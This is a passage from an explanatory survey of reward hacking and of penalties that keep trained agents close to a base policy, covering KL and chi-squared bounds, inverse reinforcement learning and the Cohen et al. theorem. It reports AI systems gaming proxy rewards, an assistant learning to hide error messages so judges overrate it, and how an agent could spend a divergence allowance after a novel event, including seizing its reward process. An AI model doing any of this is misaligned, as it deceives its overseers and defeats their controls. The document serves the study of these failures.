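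*FG-ExPO* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training. It lets the model move further from the base policy on batches of problems it mostly gets wrong, and holds it closer on batches it mostly gets right. This makes sense for finding new solutions, but it also gives the model the most freedom on the hardest problems, where METR and Ren et al. found the most cheating.

Some methods update the base policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the base policy with the current model worked better than a fixed penalty or one that shrank over time. *ARMOR* (2026) used the best model so far as the base, because performance deteriorated rapidly when the researchers penalised distance from the original one.

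The original argument for staying close no longer holds when the agent stays close to a recent model instead of to observed behaviour. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses its own policy as the next base can cause 100 times as much harm as the recorded behaviour after two rounds, and 1,000 times as much after three. A penalty for moving away from a recent model can make training more stable, but it doesn't keep the agent close to what people did.

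The penalty also fails to discourage exploits that the recent model has already learned. *ARMOR* found that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little increase in KL divergence, as long as the base policy includes those shortcuts. If the base policy uses a shortcut 10% of the time, always using it produces a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats. A much heavier penalty did not solve the problem, because it discouraged useful changes along with harmful ones.

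### A guarantee based on chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the usual penalty. They replace KL with chi-squared divergence, and they apply it to occupancy measures instead of to the probabilities of single actions. With these changes they can prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let ΔR be the gain in true return over the base policy and ΔR̃ the gain in proxy return. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and r their correlation. Then

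ΔR/σ ≥ (1/r) · ( ΔR̃/σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. If the proxy gain exceeds the penalty on the right, the true reward must have risen as well.

The proof measures both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, it has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the base policy to another can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times the square root of χ². So the unexplained part can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

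The theorem requires that the agent never does anything the base policy never does. Without this condition, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In the three-strategy example, a policy that uses C meets the condition if the base is the imitator, but not if the base is the population's real behaviour.

With the imitator as the base, r is about 0.48. For a policy that always picks B, the proxy gain is 1.17 standard deviations and the penalty is 1.08. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.13 points, and the actual gain is 0.62. For a policy that always picks C, the proxy gain is 9 standard deviations but the penalty is 27.7. The bound guarantees no gain and allows a loss of up to 27 points, and the actual loss is 15.4.

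Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). In the example, λ is about 0.45. The policy that maximises the objective picks B about 98.6% of the time and C about 1.4%, for an average true reward of 5.78. This is nearly as good as the quantilizer at q = 0.1 and much better than any KL penalty in the earlier table.

### Why small changes in action can matter

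The second change, from actions to occupancy, makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single response, because the two comparisons are then equivalent. It matters when an agent takes many steps. Suppose that at each step the base policy has a one in a thousand chance of doing something irreversible, and the new policy has a one in a hundred chance. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.014 nats, but after 100 steps the probability of having done the irreversible thing is about 10% under the base policy and 63% under the new one. A penalty on occupancy reflects this difference because the new policy spends much more of its time in the states that follow the irreversible action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee any minimum level of true reward.

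They found the effect in the insulin simulator that Pan and colleagues had used, but swapped the roles of the two rewards, so that the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy gave too much weight to the price of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

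They compared the penalties in five environments: the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, a chatbot with a large reward model as the true reward, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can cheat by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
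|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the base policy in every environment. Each kind of penalty in the table prevented nearly all of this damage, but the penalties differed in how far they let the agent improve on the base policy. For insulin, the agent did slightly worse than the base policy with a KL penalty on actions, while with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy it achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, the agent achieved only 11% of that improvement with the chi-squared penalty.

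Using chi-squared instead of KL helps less, and less consistently, than using occupancy instead of actions. For the chatbot, chi-squared and KL differ by 0.13, which is less than the spread between runs with KL. When the penalty compared only the situations the policies visited, and not their actions, KL did better than chi-squared in the epidemic simulator. In the traffic simulator, the chi-squared version of this penalty (−2.18) did worse than a KL penalty on actions.

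An occupancy penalty is also harder to compute. A program can calculate a policy's action probabilities directly, but it has to estimate how often the policy reaches each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's, and use its output as the estimate. The theorem applies to the true divergence, so the guarantee depends on how accurate this estimate is, and the network is trained on few examples of whatever the base policy rarely does.

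### Choosing the size of the penalty

For each kind of penalty, the table gives the weight that produced the highest true reward. A designer who does not know the true reward could not choose the weight this way. Laidlaw and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work well over a wider range of weights, so an approximate choice is more likely to succeed.

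Their formula for λ is another way to choose the weight, but it depends on the correlation r. In the three-strategy example, the designers can check the proxy only on A and B, so they would estimate r as 1. The formula would then set the penalty to zero, and the agent would always pick C.

They could instead let the imitator act and judge the results, which would eventually reveal that C is worth −10. But the imitator uses C so rarely that even a thousand trials could easily miss it, leaving the estimate of r at 1. The right penalty depends on the true reward of a strategy missing from the record, so a designer who won't try that strategy has to learn its value some other way.

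## The view that an agent should infer the goal behind observed behaviour

One way to value an untried strategy is to infer what people want and then estimate how well the strategy would serve it. A record of human driving contains evidence that drivers want to arrive, though almost no direct evidence of how bad it is to stop permanently on a ramp, as large agents did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. Suppose that drivers who can choose between a two-minute and a four-minute wait take the shorter one 88% of the time. Under a standard model of choice, the penalty for waiting is then one point a minute. An hour on the ramp would carry a penalty of 60 points, even if no driver has ever waited that long.

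The main attraction of inferring goals is that a goal gives a value to every strategy, including those nobody has tried, whereas a habit applies only where people have formed it. In the three-strategy example, an agent that stays close to observed behaviour has to refuse C, whatever C is worth. An agent that knew the population's goal would refuse C if it were worth −10 and use it if it were worth +10.

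Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) criticise the approach in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, but they also note that an agent with a learned reward may outperform the people it learned from, and that a reward is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites researchers who report great success using rewards inferred from expert demonstrations to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar environments.

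### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each. For every candidate, a program works out how a person with that goal would act, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. It then compares these predictions with the record and raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the method's pitfalls, describe this as Bayesian inference:

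P(R | record) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · …

where a₁ is the action that the person took in situation s₁, and so on.

The calculation needs a model of how people act on their goals. If the model assumed that they always take the best action, a single slip would rule out the true reward. Most researchers therefore assume that people take better actions more often. One common version, Boltzmann rationality, appears in Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, as

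P(a | s, R) ∝ e^(β·Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best action. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of video clips. Learning from comparisons is therefore the same kind of inference, made from judgements instead of actions.

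The three-strategy example has only one decision, so Q is the reward. People use A 60% of the time and B 40%. With β = 1, this implies that A is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, more than B, but B is actually worth one point more than A. An agent that maximised the inferred reward would mistake people's bad habit for a preference and always pick A. It would earn 5, which is less than the population's average of 5.4 that it could have matched by imitating people.

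The inference about C is better. If people chose C at least 0.3% of the time, a record of 1,000 choices would have at most about a 5% chance of containing no C. So C's reward is probably at least 4.9 points below B's, and the agent avoids C. But the record sets no lower limit on C's reward, since −10 fits it as well as −1,000. The difference matters if the agent has to weigh a small risk of causing C against some other benefit, though not if it only has to choose among the three.

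### Why nobody used C

All of this assumes that people knew about C and could have used it. Its absence has at least three possible explanations:

| Why nobody used C | What its absence reveals about its value |
|---|---|
| People knew of C and avoided it | They probably thought it worse than A and B |
| People never thought of C | Nothing |
| People were unable to use C | Nothing |

The formula for P(a | s, R) includes only the options the person could choose from. If C was never one of them, its reward does not appear in the formula, and the observed choices are equally consistent with any value of that reward. The agent therefore keeps whatever it assumed about C at the start.

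Many documented exploits were not options that people had considered and rejected. No pilot could have used the overflow bug in the carrier-landing simulator. Players could have used the second Q*bert bug, but if they didn't know about it, not using it doesn't show that they disapproved of it.

An observer who mistakes ignorance or inability for dislike can badly misjudge a person's goals. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes the person knew it was closed, the person seems to have wanted a walk rather than a drink. Similarly, an observer who wrongly thinks a person could have taken some action may conclude that the person strongly prefers not to take it.

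For C alone, this mistake only makes the agent too cautious. But inferred rewards usually attach to features that many strategies share, so an error about one strategy affects the others. If a shopper buys peanuts because the cashews have sold out, a robot that thinks there were cashews on the shelf might conclude that the shopper dislikes expensive food and plan every meal accordingly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies mistakes about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by the true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot shifts its beliefs strongly towards the opposite reward. The paper also finds that some kinds of mistake do much less damage, so a designer who is unsure of the options could err towards those.

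People may also discover C later, which can change the reason for its absence. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that tried to model people's uncertainty or mistakes still assumed that people followed a fixed policy. The paper instead tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers usually provide a proxy reward as well as a record of behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat this proxy as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In other situations, the proxy may provide no evidence about the true reward.

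They describe each route by a list of features φ, such as how many steps it takes on grass, and let the reward be a weighted sum, w·φ. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the routes that a robot would take if it followed w̃ in the training environment. The probability that the true weights are w is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · e^(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy that the designer could have written, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Suppose that the training environment contains no lava. Every possible route then has a lava feature of zero, so the weight on lava disappears from both the exponential and Z(w). The robot learns nothing about lava from the written reward, even if the designer happened to give it a weight.

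To plan under this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of candidate weights, score each route by the lowest reward any sampled candidate gives it, and choose the route with the highest score. Maximising the average reward over all candidates would make the robot behave as though the average candidate were certainly true. Since only differences in reward matter, the candidates also need a common reference point for their rewards to be comparable. The typical features of the training environment worked best as this reference point, probably because the test environments were so similar to the training environment.

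The researchers tested the idea on grid maps where a robot was supposed to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also included 5% lava. In one version, the robot could identify lava, but its designer had not considered it. In another, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally often entered the lava, and the cautious robot did so much less often.

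The harder versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. The cautious robot did about as well as before when the designer fitted a reward directly to the measurements, but every robot did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, and the inference used these labels.

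In the three-strategy example, suppose the designer wrote the rewards 5, 6 and 10 while thinking only of A and B. The 10 for C is then uninformative, and some candidate rewards put C very low. A cautious robot that is confident the designer prefers B to A will pick B and earn 6. If C is worth −10, this is the best possible result, and better than the 5 points earned by inference from the population's choices. If C is worth +10, the robot still picks B and misses out on four points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that a robot will need to ask its designer further questions.

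They also acknowledge that the true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates, and that their simple model of the designer's errors leaves out systematic bias.

A more basic problem is that the proxy can fail in the training environment itself. The boat in CoastRunners found its loop in the same game for which the researchers had adopted the score. A robot that took that game as the training environment would predict that the score leads to looping and conclude that the designers probably wanted loops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the boat race as a case in which points and winning go together at design time but not later. This works if the robot reasons about the races the designers imagined instead of the actual game, but then somebody has to tell the robot what the designers imagined.

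### Telling goals from mistakes

Some of the ambiguity about which reward explains people's behaviour is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no preference. The ambiguity is more serious when people's behaviour in one environment fits several goals that would lead to different behaviour in another.

The usual response is to observe people in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that the inferred reward then works in new environments, even if observers can't identify the true reward exactly. The proof requires actions to have sufficiently different effects in each observed environment. Formally, the transition matrices, which list the probabilities of moving between situations, must be linearly independent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar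 guarantee to people who are slightly mistaken about their task, and finds that the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator does.

That guarantee depends on randomness in the expert's choices, so it doesn't cover experts who always choose the best action. How often people choose the second-best action is evidence of how much worse it is. If an expert never chooses it, we learn only an upper limit on its value. The population in the three-strategy example chooses randomly between A and B but, like a perfect expert avoiding a worse action, never chooses C. The record therefore sets an upper limit on C's reward but no lower limit.

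Behaviour can also leave an agent's beliefs ambiguous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that the same behaviour can fit several models of how the world works, and that these models may imply different choices in a new situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann found a deeper problem, which remains even if observers know exactly what a person would do in every situation. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. In the example, the same choices are predicted whether people avoid C because it is worth −10 or C is worth +10 and they are systematically wrong about it.

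An agent with no further assumptions therefore can't protect itself against choosing the wrong goal. Suppose one reward function has the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Whatever the agent does, it falls short of the best policy by at least half this gap under at least one of that function and its negative. So the agent's worst possible loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

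Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, makes it harder to infer a person's goal. One very simple explanation is that the person has no goal and just acts as observed. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they do. A third is that the person is perfectly irrational and has the opposite desires. Each adds only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases and limits. A preference for simplicity doesn't even help distinguish a sensible reward from its negative, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language.

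Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation could supply. If someone in a spelling contest makes a mistake, curses and blushes, most people would conclude that the person wanted to spell the word correctly. An agent could adopt the same rule and treat embarrassment as a sign of failure. People broadly agree about which behaviour is irrational, so such rules need not be arbitrary. Researchers already make such assumptions when they consider only a few types of planner, and their methods can then infer preferences fairly well.

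The assumption that people mostly act sensibly on what they know is a good reply to the general theorem, since nobody needs to take seriously the possibility that people are perfectly irrational. It helps less with C, because it doesn't settle whether people knew about C.

### How accurate the model of people must be

Even if an agent's model of human behaviour is roughly right, a small error in it could produce a large error in the reward the agent infers. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the 100th. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal but is slightly wrong about how the work serves it may predict less well.

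They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do the task immediately or not at all. After she had waited six days, inference that assumed she was rational apart from random noise gave a high probability that she didn't care about the task. Inference that allowed for a common bias towards the present never did.

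Skalse and Abate measured such errors on a scale where 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the observer's estimate of a person's discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. The same is true of small errors about how the environment responds to actions. An error in β does no harm because it only rescales the reward.

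The result about discounting follows from potential-based rewards. Such a reward equals γ times the potential (the measure of progress) of the new situation minus the potential of the old one. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 can add one of these to the inferred reward without changing any prediction. If the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the addition no longer cancels, leaving a bonus of 0.01 times the potential of each new situation. The potential can be any size, so this bonus can outweigh everything the person really wants.

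Small errors in the record of behaviour can be even worse. Someone who slightly prefers an outcome chooses almost at random, and so does someone who slightly prefers to avoid it, so a tiny error in the record is enough to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, can rule out this kind of confusion.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found a worst case, in which a very small error in the model of a person leads to a very large error in the reward. But to construct it, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the record, which real biases are unlikely to do. They then proved that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

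(2/c) · KL

where KL is the divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less popular must not become popular again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. The condition sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

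Their experiments supported the hopeful conclusion. In grid maps, they simulated people who overestimated their control over their movements or cared too little about the future. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In each test, the inferred reward improved as the assumed model of the person came closer to the person's real behaviour.

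However, the reward in each experiment had only one unknown number: the value of the goal on the maps, and the position of the pad in the game. Learning where somebody wants to land is far easier than learning the value of everything they might do. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward fits the record best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false for most real problems, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies very differently.

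The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Skalse and Abate considered the worst case over all possible rewards, and they acknowledge that a narrower set of candidates might avoid some of their results if it still contained the true reward. The bound from Hong and colleagues can also be too loose to be useful. For example, if there are five actions and rewards of at most 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the real one is 0.98, their formula allows a divergence of up to 500 nats. They also point out that even a small error in the reward doesn't guarantee good performance in a new environment, because some environments greatly amplify the error.

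### Learned rewards on unfamiliar behaviour

Experiments with reward models directly test whether a learned goal carries over to new strategies. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, which a program generated from the true reward. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

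| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward also scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the failures came from the reward and not the training.

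The feeding task shows how such an error arises. Nearly all of the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, where a reward for moving the spoon further back agrees with a reward for bringing it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned something like a reward for moving the spoon back, and the trained robot moved it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The comparisons were accurate, but they included few attempts that distinguished the two goals. Removing measurements unrelated to the true reward helped a great deal in the reaching task, though the designers of a real system may not know which ones to remove.

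In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done in Atari games. With a simulated running robot, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. Longer training produced a better original agent but worse new ones. They suggest that a skilled agent supplied mostly clips of good running, so the reward model had few examples of how bad running becomes good, which matter to a new agent because it starts out running badly. If they are right, a record of expert behaviour may be an especially poor guide to strategies that experts don't use.

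In another test, an agent earned rewards for staying in one of two rooms. It spent most of its time there, so the reward model had little data about the other room and sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards in it. Some new agents went there for those rewards and earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, these errors mostly cancelled out, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

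Learned rewards do sometimes work when new agents are trained on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used human-style preferences to correct a hand-written proxy instead of learning a reward from scratch. New agents trained on the corrected proxies performed almost optimally in traffic, epidemic and blood glucose simulations. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Longer training gives an agent more time to find behaviour that the corrections never covered.

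Two papers from 2026 found similar failures in newer systems. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a reward model for a language model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model exploited this until its training collapsed. *CriticHack* studied reward models that score robots from camera images. One gave as high a score for opening the upper drawer as for opening the drawer named in the instructions. During training, robots opened the correct drawer more often, but wrong-object failures also became more common. The reward model could still distinguish successes from failures overall, so a developer who checked only its accuracy and the robots' success rate would have missed the problem.

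### Judges who see only part of what happened

A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that people have judged, if they didn't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A person who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. The person dislikes visible errors, so the assistant learns to hide them.

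In an invented example, an untouched computer is worth 0 and a failed installation −10. A judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the judge values the log at −1. A model trained on such judgements learns that a hidden failure is worth −1 and a visible one −10, so it gains nine points by hiding the message.

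Lang and colleagues show that standard training on people's comparisons rewards what the judges believe happened, even with unlimited data. They prove that when the resulting policy falls short of the best one, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the judges overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up some actual performance to correct judges who underestimate it, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary logs.

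Lang and colleagues explore modelling the judge's beliefs as a remedy. If the designers know that the judge sees a 90% chance of an untouched computer and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they can treat the −1 as a weighted average of the unknown values of those two outcomes. If they can also assume that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, they can solve for both values and get 0 and −10. Lang and colleagues found cases like this, in which a correct account of the judge's beliefs removes the ambiguity entirely and small errors in that account do little harm. Without the extra assumption, the average has many solutions, including some in which hiding a failure is good. They also found cases of this kind, in which the judgements fit goals that would lead to arbitrarily bad policies, and more judgements of the same sort can't show which goal is right.

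## The view that a record cannot rule out what it never shows

A record of behaviour can fit several goals that would lead to very different policies. The problem remains even if nobody tries to infer a goal, because the record can also fit several accounts of what people would do in a situation they have never faced. Cohen and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual way of keeping an agent close to observed behaviour, which is to penalise its distance from an imitator. A careful imitator accounts for how little data it has, so it rules out very little, and the agent can use strategies that the imitator has not ruled out.

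Cohen and colleagues trust the human population to avoid certain bad outcomes, and a KL limit measured from the population's real policy would keep those outcomes rare. But the designers don't have that policy, only a record of people's behaviour and a model trained on it.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Training an imitator reduces the KL divergence from the population to the imitator. This heavily penalises giving too little probability to things people do, but hardly penalises giving a little probability to things people never do. To control an agent, designers need the divergence from the agent to the population, which averages over what the agent does. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations are enough to calculate the first divergence but not the second. The second depends on how likely the experts would be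 to take the agent's actions, and a record doesn't contain those probabilities.

In the three-strategy example, a policy that always picks C is infinitely far from the population but only ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator. A limit of 7 nats from the imitator would therefore let the agent pick C every time.

More data would help a little. If the imitator gives C a probability of about 1/n after n choices without it, a thousand times as much data raises the penalty for always picking C from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. But in this example people face the same choice again and again. More data may not help at all in a situation the record doesn't include.

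### A theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could predict behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more. The imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to what people actually did, then predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of careful prediction.

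Let E be an event that has never happened before and now happens, and let h be the history up to that point. U is the score that the agent maximises, and v is any level of expected score below the best possible. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. The theorem states that some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))

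where ξ is the imitator, ξ(h) is the probability it gave to the history, and d is a constant. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's life and is in bits, each worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. (The paper divides the right-hand side by ln 2, which makes the bound looser than its proof requires.) In other words, after a new event with a short description, the agent can get close to the highest possible score while staying within a fixed distance of the imitator. The distance doesn't depend on how safely the people in the record behaved.

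The proof works by adding a clause to each program. Suppose one program predicts that drivers will go on driving normally. A second predicts the same until every traffic light in the city fails at once, and from then on predicts that drivers will do whatever maximises the proxy reward. If the lights have never all failed at once, both programs have predicted the record equally well, so the record can't change their relative weights. The second has less weight only because it is longer. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the second program's weight is about a millionth of the first's.

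The same clause can be added to every program the imitator considers, so programs that predict reward-maximising behaviour once the lights fail hold at least a millionth of the total weight. The imitator must therefore give any sequence of actions at least a millionth of the probability that a reward-maximising policy would give it. Neither the logarithm of the likelihood ratio nor the KL divergence can exceed 20 bits (13.9 nats).

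The terms in the bound correspond to the parts of the clause, which has to describe the event, the score and a search for actions that achieve the score. The last term specifies when the search stops, and v can be chosen to keep that term short. A policy found by such a search may behave in very complicated ways, but "find the actions that lead to the most reward" is a short description of it.

The figure of twenty bits is invented and very low. Cohen and colleagues call d small but don't calculate it. A search program of only 100 bytes would take 800 bits, or about 555 nats, which is far more than most designers would knowingly allow. However, this amount counts only once. Averaged over a million actions, it is less than 0.0006 nats per action, so a per-action limit that looks strict could still permit the switch.

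The agent also doesn't have to switch immediately. It can behave exactly as the imitator predicts, using none of its allowance, until a suitable event occurs. After it switches, the imitator predicts from a history that includes the agent's own strange actions. The programs that predicted those actions gain weight, so continuing uses little of the allowance.

The theorem does not itself show that high scores are harmful. If the proxy measured the right thing, the same result would show that an agent close to an imitator could do a great deal of good. Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal reward requires unacceptable behaviour, such as taking control of the process that supplies the reward. They base this assumption partly on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about proxies that leave things out.

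### Why more data helps so slowly

The length of the record doesn't appear in the bound. A longer record matters only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in a person's second month of life with the simplest one last month. Last month's event would take longer to describe, but perhaps not much longer.

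They prove that as the record gets longer, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the record's length. They count the arrival of a particular moment as an event. Most 100-digit numbers take about 100 digits to write down, but 10^99 takes only a few characters. Similarly, however long the record is, some later moment has a very short description, so its arrival is a simple event still to come.

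This is weaker practical evidence than it seems, because no real agent will reach step 10^99. The danger arises only if a simple new event occurs within the agent's lifetime. As evidence that this can happen, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model in its basic text-predicting form. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A smaller model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher.

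The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty on each token (a word or part of a word). Either the agent found a strategy whose score outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent learned nothing. They instead gave the agent a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent, as teacher, learned to say nothing, and the two exchanged empty lines for the rest of the conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. It used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so each further empty line used very little. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole allowance on the same strategy, but that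 wasn't enough to change the spacing or to silence the student reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

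The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total allowance, which halved the divergence per token. The 10-nat agent produced empty lines about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent produced them more often. The longer conversation only gave the agent more time after the switch. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

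With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. But they are guessing about the record and have not measured it. Text from the web probably includes damaged transcripts with blank lines, so Mixtral may have been trained on examples of silent teachers even if no real teacher acts this way.

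They acknowledge other limits. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic, and the systems were too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes. The experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximising strategies tend to be simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it maximised this particular reward. It does support the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little KL divergence. There were only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent earned much less reward than in the others. This may make exploitation look more reliable than it was.

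The ARMOR results from 2026 are consistent with this, but they concern shortcuts the base policy already used, so they don't test the claim about unprecedented events.

### What happens to the proxy at the extremes

The theorem explains how an agent could leave the range of observed behaviour. How much harm this does depends on how reliable the proxy is outside that range. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, which MIRI lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

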